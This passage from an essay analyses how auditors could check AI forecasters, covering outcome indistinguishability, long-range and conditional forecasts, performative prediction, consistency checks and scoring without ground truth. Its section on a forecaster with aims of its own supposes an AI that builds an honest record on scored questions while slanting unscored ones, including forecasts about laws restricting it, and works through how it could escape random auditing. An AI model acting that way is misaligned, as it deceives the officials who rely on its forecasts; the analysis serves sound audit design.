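*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard that depends explicitly on the auditor's abilities. In its example, a medical board audits a program's estimates of patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the program's estimates. If the program gives a patient a 70% chance of survival, the simulated patient survives with probability 70%. The program passes if the board can't tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated.

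Formally, an auditor is a procedure A that looks at a case and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. The forecaster satisfies the standard for a set of auditors if, for every A in the set,

|P(A answers 1 on real outcomes) − P(A answers 1 on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, each of which allows stronger tests.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Equivalent for an AI forecaster |
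|---|---|---|
| None | Cases and outcomes | Questions with real or simulated answers |
| Sample | The prediction for each case as well | A published track record |
| Oracle | The right to request predictions for other cases | The right to query a frozen model |
| Code | The full program | The model's weights and the code around it |

With sample access, the standard is roughly equivalent to calibration within many groups at once. Suppose a forecaster gives every country a 40% chance of recession, and recessions then happen in 50% of the oil exporters and 30% of an equal number of other countries. The forecaster is calibrated overall, but an auditor who separates the two groups will find the error. Each group needs enough questions for this to work. An auditor who tests 40 groups should also expect about two to fail at the 5% level by chance.

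A forecaster is much harder to fake when auditors can query it. A developer can build a program that passes the sample-access test without making it much more complex than the auditors' own procedures. Dwork and colleagues show that, under widely held assumptions about computing, this isn't generally possible when auditors also have query access. They conclude that auditors should have at least query access. A government could require this in its contract with a forecasting company, so that government auditors don't have to rely on a record the company chose to publish.

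A forecast can pass an audit and still be wrong. Suppose half the firms on a list are certain to fail and the other half to survive, but the auditors cannot tell which are which. A forecaster that says 50% for every firm will pass, because its simulated outcomes look like the real ones. An auditor with better data or a more capable AI assistant might later separate the two groups and expose the error. Passing shows only that these auditors, with the access and computing power they had, could find no fault in the forecasts.

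## Policy questions that a track record does not reach

A finance minister may want to know what will happen in thirty years, or what would follow from a tax that parliament might never pass. AI forecasters' track records come from other questions, mostly about whether some event would happen within a few months. Even if luck and leaked answers played no part in them, those records may be weak evidence of how well the same systems would answer the minister's questions.

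### Answers that come after the decision

Astral Codex Ten asked about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the US infection rate would halve by 2040, a system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Donors have to decide now whether to fund the project. The three forecasts may be similar only because the forecasters used the same evidence.

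Good records of how accurate people's long-range forecasts have been are scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are worded too vaguely to judge. Others are clear but give only a single number. A 1980 forecast, for example, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. An auditor can't check the calibration of such a forecast because it doesn't indicate how large an error to expect.

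Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, studied probabilities that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 for the spread of nuclear weapons and for changes in national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. All the outcomes were known by 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with longer time horizons on topics where specialists had no edge in the shorter forecasts. This gives some support to extrapolating from short-run scores, since knowledge that helped over five years seems to have helped somewhat over longer periods too.

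The support is weak, though, because the samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and the team chose slow-moving variables to give them "a sporting chance". Scores over 25 years can also depend on a single event that almost happened. The specialists' lead grew when the team rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when it rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

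Economists have also found some calibration in long-run forecasts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six statistical models on ten variables in many countries. For variables that tend to return to a long-run average, a simple model that predicts each year's value from the previous year's was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. But a model can be well calibrated with very wide ranges, which may not help a minister choose a contribution rate.

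Small errors in short-run forecasts can also become large ones over decades. If a disaster has the same chance f each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An annual risk of 1% compounds to 26% over 30 years, and an annual risk of 3% compounds to 60%. As in the earlier example of failing banks, an auditor would need about 780 one-year forecasts to tell those two annual risks apart. A forecaster could therefore have a respectable short-run record and still be badly wrong about the next 30 years.

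No AI system has a track record of forecasting over decades. The nearest evidence comes from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark that asks AI models about simulated worlds. In the strategy game FreeCiv, 24 models were asked for values that various quantities had only a 25% chance of exceeding. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded those values 56% of the time. Models made the same mistake with historical records of measles in US states, where outcomes exceeded the values 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. These were general-purpose models, mostly on their lowest reasoning settings, so the best forecasting systems may do better. But the mistake would matter for policy, because the models underestimated how far things could grow.

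### Conditions that never come true

An auditor can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. Detecting a gap of 0.02 in Brier score between two forecasters takes about 441 resolved questions, by the sample-size formula used earlier. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, the auditor has to start with about 4,400 questions.

The forecasts that resolve can also give a false picture of the rest. Suppose a government considers ten job-training schemes, and a forecaster predicts what share of trainees would be in work a year later under each. The true share is 50% for all ten, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best-looking scheme will have a forecast of about 56%. If the government adopts that scheme, only 50% of its trainees will be in work a year later, and the forecaster will look too optimistic, although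 its errors over all ten schemes average zero. A forecaster whose scored forecasts are consistently too optimistic may therefore have no overall bias.

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around November 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and would improve gradually.

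In the institute's newer benchmark, models forecast an event in FreeCiv, learned one true fact about what would happen later in the game, and then forecast the event again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten. But the size of the change was wrong so often that the second forecasts were, on average, no more accurate than the first. The average squared gap between the second forecasts and the true probability was 0.119.

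Most of that error came from misjudging the game rather than from handling the conditions. A forecaster who knew the event's true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have had an average squared gap of only 0.015. The test therefore doesn't show how much worse the models are at conditional questions as such.

### When a correct conditional forecast misleads

A conditional forecast can be exactly right and still lead a government to the wrong decision. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether a bad economy in 2027 would be more likely if Democrats won in 2026. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then persists. The state of the economy in 2026 is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the condition and the outcome.

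The table gives an invented example of 200 similar countries where parliaments tend to cut payroll taxes when a slump is coming. It lists how often unemployment then rises.

| | With a tax cut | Without a tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Slump coming | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| No slump coming | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All countries | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The tax cut lowers the chance of rising unemployment by ten percentage points whether or not a slump is coming. But a forecaster that can't see the slump coming should put the chance of rising unemployment at 50% if parliament passes the cut and 30% if it doesn't, because parliament is more likely to pass it when a slump is coming. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a minister who compared them would reject the cut even though it reduces the risk.

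The minister needs to know that unemployment would rise in 35% of countries if they all cut the tax, and in 45% if none did. A forecaster that gave those figures instead would answer the minister's question, but its expected Brier score would be worse by 0.15², or 0.0225. That difference is larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench. Scoring conditional forecasts against outcomes can therefore give a better score to the forecaster that is less useful for choosing a policy.

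One remedy is to ask for more conditional forecasts. In the example, separate forecasts for countries with and without a coming slump would reveal the true effect. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but only moderately expensive for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on choosing the right variables. If the forecaster leaves out the slump, the comparison is still misleading. If the forecaster holds constant something that the tax cut itself changes, such as how many workers firms hire, the forecasts can hide the tax cut's effect.

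Another remedy is to ask the AI system for a policy's causal effect. FutureSearch added an option for this after reading a draft of Astral Codex Ten's article. Customers may get better answers from it, but no one can check this against outcomes unless a government assigns the policy by lottery.

AI models have shown some causal skill in simulated worlds, where researchers can replay events with and without a policy. Lee and colleagues asked models how many people would catch a disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But the researchers imposed the vaccination themselves, so there were no confounders. Only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations on the easier question of how the disease would spread without a vaccine.

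### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, an effect that Juan Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in a 2020 paper. The chance of a yes-or-no event is then a function p(f) of the published forecast f. They call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, which under the Brier score means f = p(f). A performatively optimal prediction has the lowest expected loss, counting its own influence on the outcome.

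Suppose a sound bank has a 5% chance of failing this year. Depositors ignore any forecast that puts the chance of failure at 20% or less, but if a trusted AI system forecasts 60% or more, nearly all of them withdraw their money and the bank almost certainly fails.

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.020 |

Both forecasts are stable, and a forecaster that always published either one would be perfectly calibrated. Of a hundred such banks, about five would fail after the first forecast and about 98 after the second. The second forecast causes banks to fail, but it scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict, and it is also performatively optimal.

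The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the forecaster can't affect the p(1 − p) part of the expected score. Here the forecaster can reduce that part by pushing p towards 0 or 1.

Conversely, a useful warning can make the system's record worse. If the system correctly gives another bank a 40% chance of failing, and the central bank responds with a loan that cuts the chance to 2%, the forecast's expected Brier score is 0.164, even though the warning may have saved the bank.

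An auditor can avoid both distortions by having the forecaster seal some forecasts until the outcomes are known. This measures how well the system predicts what happens when nobody has heard its forecasts, but a government asks for forecasts to act on them. The government would also need to know p(f) for forecasts that nobody has published. Harford observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make them.

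### When the world changes

Forecasters learn from the past, so their track records can mislead when the process they are forecasting changes. AI progress is a clear recent example. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. In September, AI solved one about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities verified that proof by computer.

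A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But there have been many surprises. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including some he made as a member of a forecasting panel, with results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
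| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These errors aren't independent, because faster progress than expected would cause all of them. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

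A forecaster's average accuracy over many topics can hide a serious weakness in one of them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included subject experts and superforecasters, who had the best records on world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so more.

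The wording of a question can also hide the mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance that AI will solve or help solve a Millennium Problem by 2027. His forecast is this low because the question requires recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. A solution published in September 2026 could not be recognized before September 2028. Mayland's 2% should therefore score very well, but a minister who read it as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027 would be badly misled.

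Adding a correction for faster AI progress wouldn't be safe either, because some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. One is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from a well-known benchmark with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it could handle at Google.

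A good record of forecasting AI doesn't carry over easily to politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo correctly anticipated chatbots, AI agents and the scale of training runs. The essay's political forecasts mostly failed, including a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo argues that extending trend lines works for AI capabilities but not for questions such as whether the US and China will negotiate.

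These limits also give people an excuse to dismiss forecasts they dislike. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow AI development, a goal many of his allies are working towards. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems are reliable, and admitted that dismissing the forecasts this way looked bad. He may be right, but the systems' track records can't show whether he is.

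### A forecaster with aims of its own

A forecaster might lack skill on questions nobody can score, or it might have the skill and not use it. Suppose an AI system prefers some outcomes to others, perhaps because of a flaw in its training. If it forecast badly on questions that resolve, people would notice and replace it. It could therefore forecast honestly on those, build an excellent record, and slant the forecasts that nobody will check, such as those about the effects of a law that would restrict its use. People would rely more on the slanted forecasts as its record improved.

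The argument needs several assumptions:

- The system has aims that a slanted forecast could advance.
- It can tell which questions someone will score.
- Its honesty on scored questions doesn't carry over to the others.
- Officials act on its forecasts without finding the slant some other way.

The first assumption is the most disputed. Astral Codex Ten takes almost the opposite view, that AI systems are easier to trust than prediction markets on unscored questions. Traders make money by exploiting the exact wording of a question, whereas an AI system has no money at stake and can answer the question the customer meant. This is reasonable for a system that only tries to be helpful, but a track record can't show that a system is one, because a strategic forecaster would have the same record. A system's aims could also come from outside it, and the article warns that a technology company might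 be biased or a government might impose a bias.

The main objection is to the second assumption. If the system can't tell which questions will be scored, it has to treat every question as if it might be. An auditor could collect many forecasts and then choose a random sample to score. Conditional questions suit this approach when the forecaster doesn't know which conditions will be met.

Random scoring reduces the slant but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the system gains g for each percentage point by which it slants a forecast, and a slant of d points costs it c × d² if the auditor scores that forecast, since the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error. If the auditor scores a share s of the forecasts, the system's expected net gain is

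g × d − s × c × d²

The net gain is largest when the slant is d = g ÷ (2 × s × c). A system that would slant its forecasts by 2 points if the auditor scored all of them would slant them by 20 points if the auditor scored one in ten. Raising the penalty makes the slant smaller but never removes the incentive to slant, because the gain from a very small slant is larger than the expected penalty.

The reply also works only for questions that could be scored. A capable system can infer that nobody will learn the answer to a question about 2060 for decades, and that no outcome will reveal the effect of a law compared with not passing it. An auditor could try to disguise such questions by changing names and dates, or by mixing them with questions about invented countries whose answers the auditor already knows. But the forecast depends on the details of the real case, and removing more of them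 makes the answer less applicable to the government's decision.

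## Checks that stand in for the missing outcome

An auditor can't wait until 2060 to learn whether a forecast about a pension fund was accurate, but can run proxy checks today, which test for things that tend to go with accuracy. The auditor can look for contradictions among a system's forecasts, compare those forecasts with other forecasters' answers, or score the system on events that happen sooner or in a simulation.

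### Contradictions between forecasts

Some pairs of forecasts can't both be right. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and someone who knows nothing about football can see that.

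In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr turn this idea into a general method. The auditor finds questions that are related in a way that constrains their true answers. For example, if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. If the system's answers violate the constraint, at least one of them is wrong, though the auditor can't yet tell which.

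"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. The program rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such artificial positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Large errors were rarer in positions from real games. Swapping the two players' pieces in 400,000 of those changed the rating by more than 0.25 in only 0.01% of cases. But in one master-level game, the program recommended a move that let the opponent force checkmate, and its estimate of the player's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move.

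These results support the assumption that a superhuman forecaster would still make material errors, and show that amateurs can sometimes prove such errors. When the team gave Leela enough computing power to search eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but did not disappear. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as a random search.

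### A guaranteed profit

If a system's forecasts contradict each other, a trader who could bet at those odds could profit whatever happens. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a country's birth rate keeps falling until 2040, a 50% chance that the state pension fund runs out of money by 2060 if the birth rate does keep falling, and a 40% chance that both happen. The first two forecasts imply a 30% chance of both (60% × 50%), so the third contradicts them.

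Suppose the system has to trade at these prices. A contract on A costs $0.60 and pays $1 if A happens. A contract on "B given A" costs $0.50, pays $1 if both happen, and is refunded if A doesn't happen. The table shows the trader's gain or loss in dollars.

| Trade | Both happen | Only A happens | A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy half a contract on A for $0.30 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Buy one contract on B given A for $0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
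| Sell one contract on both for $0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The trader gains $0.10 in every case, so the auditor can tell that the forecasts are faulty without waiting until 2060. But the auditor doesn't know which one to correct. The auditor could remove the contradiction by lowering the chance of both A and B to 30%, raising the chance of A to 80%, or raising the chance of B given A to 67%.

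The profit also depends on how many contracts the system will trade at the same price. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine a market maker that raises a contract's price as people buy it. They measure inconsistency by the largest profit a trader could guarantee against it. If a is the forecast for A, b for B given A and c for both, the measure works out as

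V = −2 × ln(√(a × b × c) + √((1 − a × b) × (1 − c)))

V is zero when c = a × b, and 0.011 in the pension example. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01. Giving 50% and 51% produces a V of 0.0001, so small random differences between answers hardly count. Contradictions near 0% or 100% count for more. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its opposite add up to 90%, which is also ten points away from the required 100%, but their V is 0.057.

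### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. They used 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles, all with known answers. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A high positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

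| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
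| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same multiplication rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The multiplication rules, including the one in the pension example, predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. Other rules were nearly useless, and on news questions the forecasters whose answers for an event and its opposite were most consistent were, if anything, less accurate. With so few forecasters and so many correlations, the highest figures probably overstate how well the best rules predict accuracy, but the same two rules are unlikely to have ranked near the top on both sets by chance.

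Better models may be better at everything, including logic, so Paleka and colleagues checked how well the models' errors on a general knowledge test predicted their Brier scores. They found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The multiplication rule predicted the scores better, so it seems to measure something closer to forecasting skill. No one knows whether this holds for much stronger forecasters, or for questions about 2060. The team has published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will give some evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

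### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the multiplication rules, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and this may be partly why those rules are more informative. But a forecaster can pass all ten checks and still be badly wrong, because the rules only compare forecasts with one another. A system that used an outdated table of death rates throughout could make coherent forecasts about pensioners, spending and the pension fund, all of them too optimistic.

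Making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a program that replaced a model's answers to a group of related questions with the prices at which a trader would make the largest guaranteed profit. In the pension example, it would replace 60%, 50% and 40% with about 63%, 55% and 35%. The adjusted forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This isn't surprising, because the program reconciles contradictory answers without adding any information about birth rates.

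Training a model to pass a check destroys the check's value as evidence. Suppose half of all forecasters are sound, and that 95% of the sound ones pass a check but only 60% of the unsound ones do. A forecaster that passes then has a 61% chance of being sound, and one that fails has an 11% chance. If developers train the unsound forecasters until 95% of them pass too, a forecaster has a 50% chance of being sound whether it passes or fails. An unsound model could pass a consistency check, for example, by guessing one answer and calculating the others from it.

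Auditors can defend a check by keeping it secret, or by having another AI system generate new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. The adjusted forecaster improved little on rules that the adjustment didn't cover, which suggests that secret checks would keep some of their value. But a developer could train on so many kinds of rules that no secret rule would be really new.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

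An organiser can also score forecasters by how well they predict other people's answers. The simplest version pays two people if their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species but doubts that anyone else will has a better chance of being paid for writing "lynx", so the scheme favours common knowledge over expertise.

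In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to avoid this by dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and scoring each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and reach sensible conclusions, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

But other outcomes are possible. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They might all say 0 to save effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after weeks of modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer survives under these conditions:

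- Anna always works hard, and the others know that at least one person does.
- The prize is worth the effort.
- Everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same answer.

In a test of the method, 1,284 people answered ten questions about things such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for closely predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest by lottery. The groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale where lower is better. People rewarded for predicting the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for predicting the panel (p = 0.03).

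Lehmann objects that the participants weren't predicting people like themselves. Most of them probably expected superforecasters to be closer to the truth than they were themselves, so their best guess at the panel's answer was their best guess at the truth. A superhuman forecaster is in the opposite position, because the reference group judging it knows less than it does.

Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams' medians were fairly similar. The authors argue that the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight. But nobody could observe the deaths each policy would have prevented, so the teams' agreement might reflect either shared knowledge or shared mistakes.

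#### When the forecaster knows more than the group

A forecaster gets a worse score for reporting a forecast based on information the reference group doesn't have. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who has read an important article in a language that few others know. They suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person's chance is 0.1%, the team will miss it about 95% of the time.

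Suppose a superhuman forecaster estimates that a pension fund has a 20% chance of running out of money, and predicts that the group's median forecast will be 5%. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasts close to that median, so if the forecaster optimises only for its score, it will report 5%. If it gives the score three times as much weight as reporting its own estimate, it will minimise (f − 20)² + 3 × (f − 5)², where f is the percentage it reports, and report about 9%. An auditor who used reciprocal scoring to find the best forecaster would also rank a system that honestly reported 20% below a worse one that agreed with the group.

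Agreement is more useful for picking out good human forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that telling consistently accurate people from lucky ones takes about 100 resolved questions, and suggests proxy scores as a faster method. A skilled reference group can identify forecasters up to roughly its own level of skill.

### Correcting an unreliable answer key

Surrogate scoring replaces the unknown outcome with an imperfect substitute and corrects for its mistakes. Suppose an AI system forecasts which job-training schemes raised employment, and a panel of economists votes on each scheme afterwards. The panel votes no on a fraction e₁ of the schemes that worked, and yes on a fraction e₀ of those that didn't. Let S₁ be the forecast's Brier score if the scheme worked and S₀ its score if it didn't. The corrected scores are

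- if the panel votes yes: ((1 − e₀) × S₁ − e₁ × S₀) ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- if the panel votes no: ((1 − e₁) × S₀ − e₀ × S₁) ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁).

If the forecast is 80%, S₁ is 0.04 and S₀ is 0.64. With e₁ = 20% and e₀ = 10%, the corrected scores are −0.131 for a yes vote and 0.726 for a no vote. Because e₁ is 20%, a scheme that worked gets a yes vote 80% of the time, so its average score is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04. This equals S₁, the score the auditor would give if they knew the scheme had worked. For schemes that didn't work, the average likewise equals S₀.

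*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) proves that honest forecasts then get the best expected score whatever other forecasters do. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, but it depends on knowing the error rates. The correction also fails if e₀ + e₁ = 1, because the votes then carry no information.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates from the forecasters' own reports when no answers are available. The method requires many questions, at least three forecasters on each, and knowledge of whether yes or no is more often the true answer. Each forecaster must do better than chance and use the same strategy on every question, and the forecasters' errors must be independent given the true answer. On data from human participants, the resulting scores came close to the true Brier scores.

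The independence condition is hard for AI systems to meet because they often make the same mistakes. If the panel and the forecaster relied on the same flawed study, the panel would approve the forecaster's errors, and no correction based on average error rates would reveal them. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scoring on scientific claims that might never be retested, and acknowledges that little can be concluded about whether the method identified the best experts without knowing which claims are true.

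### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses the last forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters take turns adding a forecast after seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. The market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and pays the others according to how far they moved the market towards the final forecast.

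If a forecaster moves the probability from 40% to 60% and the final forecast is 70%, the payment is 0.7 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or 0.16. If the final forecast is 30%, the forecaster loses 0.16. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters aren't rewarded for all giving the same uninformative answer.

The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen everyone else's and has new information too. Telling the truth is an equilibrium if everyone else does so and these assumptions hold:

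- The forecasters are rational, don't mind risk, and know this about one another.
- They start from the same beliefs.
- Each possible piece of evidence leads to a different forecast, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw.
- Their pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome.
- No piece of evidence is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

In theory, this design protects a forecaster that knows something the others can't see, because they can infer it from the forecast. In practice, people who expected 5% would have to know how much to trust a superhuman forecaster's 20%. The forecaster would lose money despite being right if they pulled the market back to 5%, and if they deferred to it completely, the final forecast would just be the forecaster's own.

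The theorem also requires enough later evidence to outweigh one forecaster's influence. Suppose an AI system has evidence that is right 99% of the time. The theorem then requires about 35 later forecasters, with independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, to ensure that the system can't expect to shift the final forecast more than one percentage point from its own honest belief. If the later forecasters' evidence is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to about 380.

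Srinivasan and colleagues say the design still needs empirical tests. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 similar methods and found the evidence for them "sparse and weak". In one experiment, people who repeatedly played a simple version soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because cheating was easy and honesty took no effort. But copies of one AI model might coordinate even more easily, since they tend to choose the same answers without communicating.

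### Outcomes that arrive sooner

Auditors can also test a long-range forecast against something that happens earlier. Suppose one system gives a 4% chance that a pension fund will run out of money by 2060 and another gives 20%. Both accept that 70% of funds that eventually fail have low reserves by 2031, compared with 10% of those that survive. The forecasts then imply different chances of low reserves in 2031:

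- 4% forecast: 0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 12.4%
- 20% forecast: 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 22%

The indicator shrinks the difference between the systems from 16 percentage points to about 10. If the 20% figure is right, an auditor would need about 580 similar funds to tell which system is better using the funds' reserves in 2031, compared with about 200 using their outcomes in 2060. Using three times as many funds is reasonable if that many comparable funds exist, because the auditor gets the answer 29 years earlier.

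The indicator can also test whether a system's later forecasts match its earlier conditional ones. By the same figures, the system that forecasts 4% should raise its forecast to 23% if reserves are low in 2031 and lower it to 1.4% if they aren't. The auditor can record those conditional forecasts now. If reserves turn out to be low and the forecast is still 4%, the system has to cite new evidence that explains why.

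All this depends on the 70% and the 10%, which are also claims about the long run. Auditors can estimate them from older pension funds, but the relationship may have changed since. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive" and suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments of which questions are most revealing. That may help auditors choose indicators, but it has the same weakness as relying on agreement, because an indicator that only one forecaster understood would score badly.

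Many long forecasts also have components that auditors can score every year. A pension forecast depends on births, deaths, migration, wages and investment returns. Scoring the Social Security actuaries' one-year forecasts, for example, might have revealed their bias sooner. But a system could forecast every component well until 2035 and still be wrong about 2060, perhaps because it misjudged what a future parliament would do when the fund ran low. A strategic forecaster could also report the components honestly and slant only the last step.

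### Replaying a game

A simulation can supply outcomes that can't be observed in the real world. In 2017 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed rerunning games of *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires, to score forecasts of what would have happened under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute now tests AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free clone of the game.

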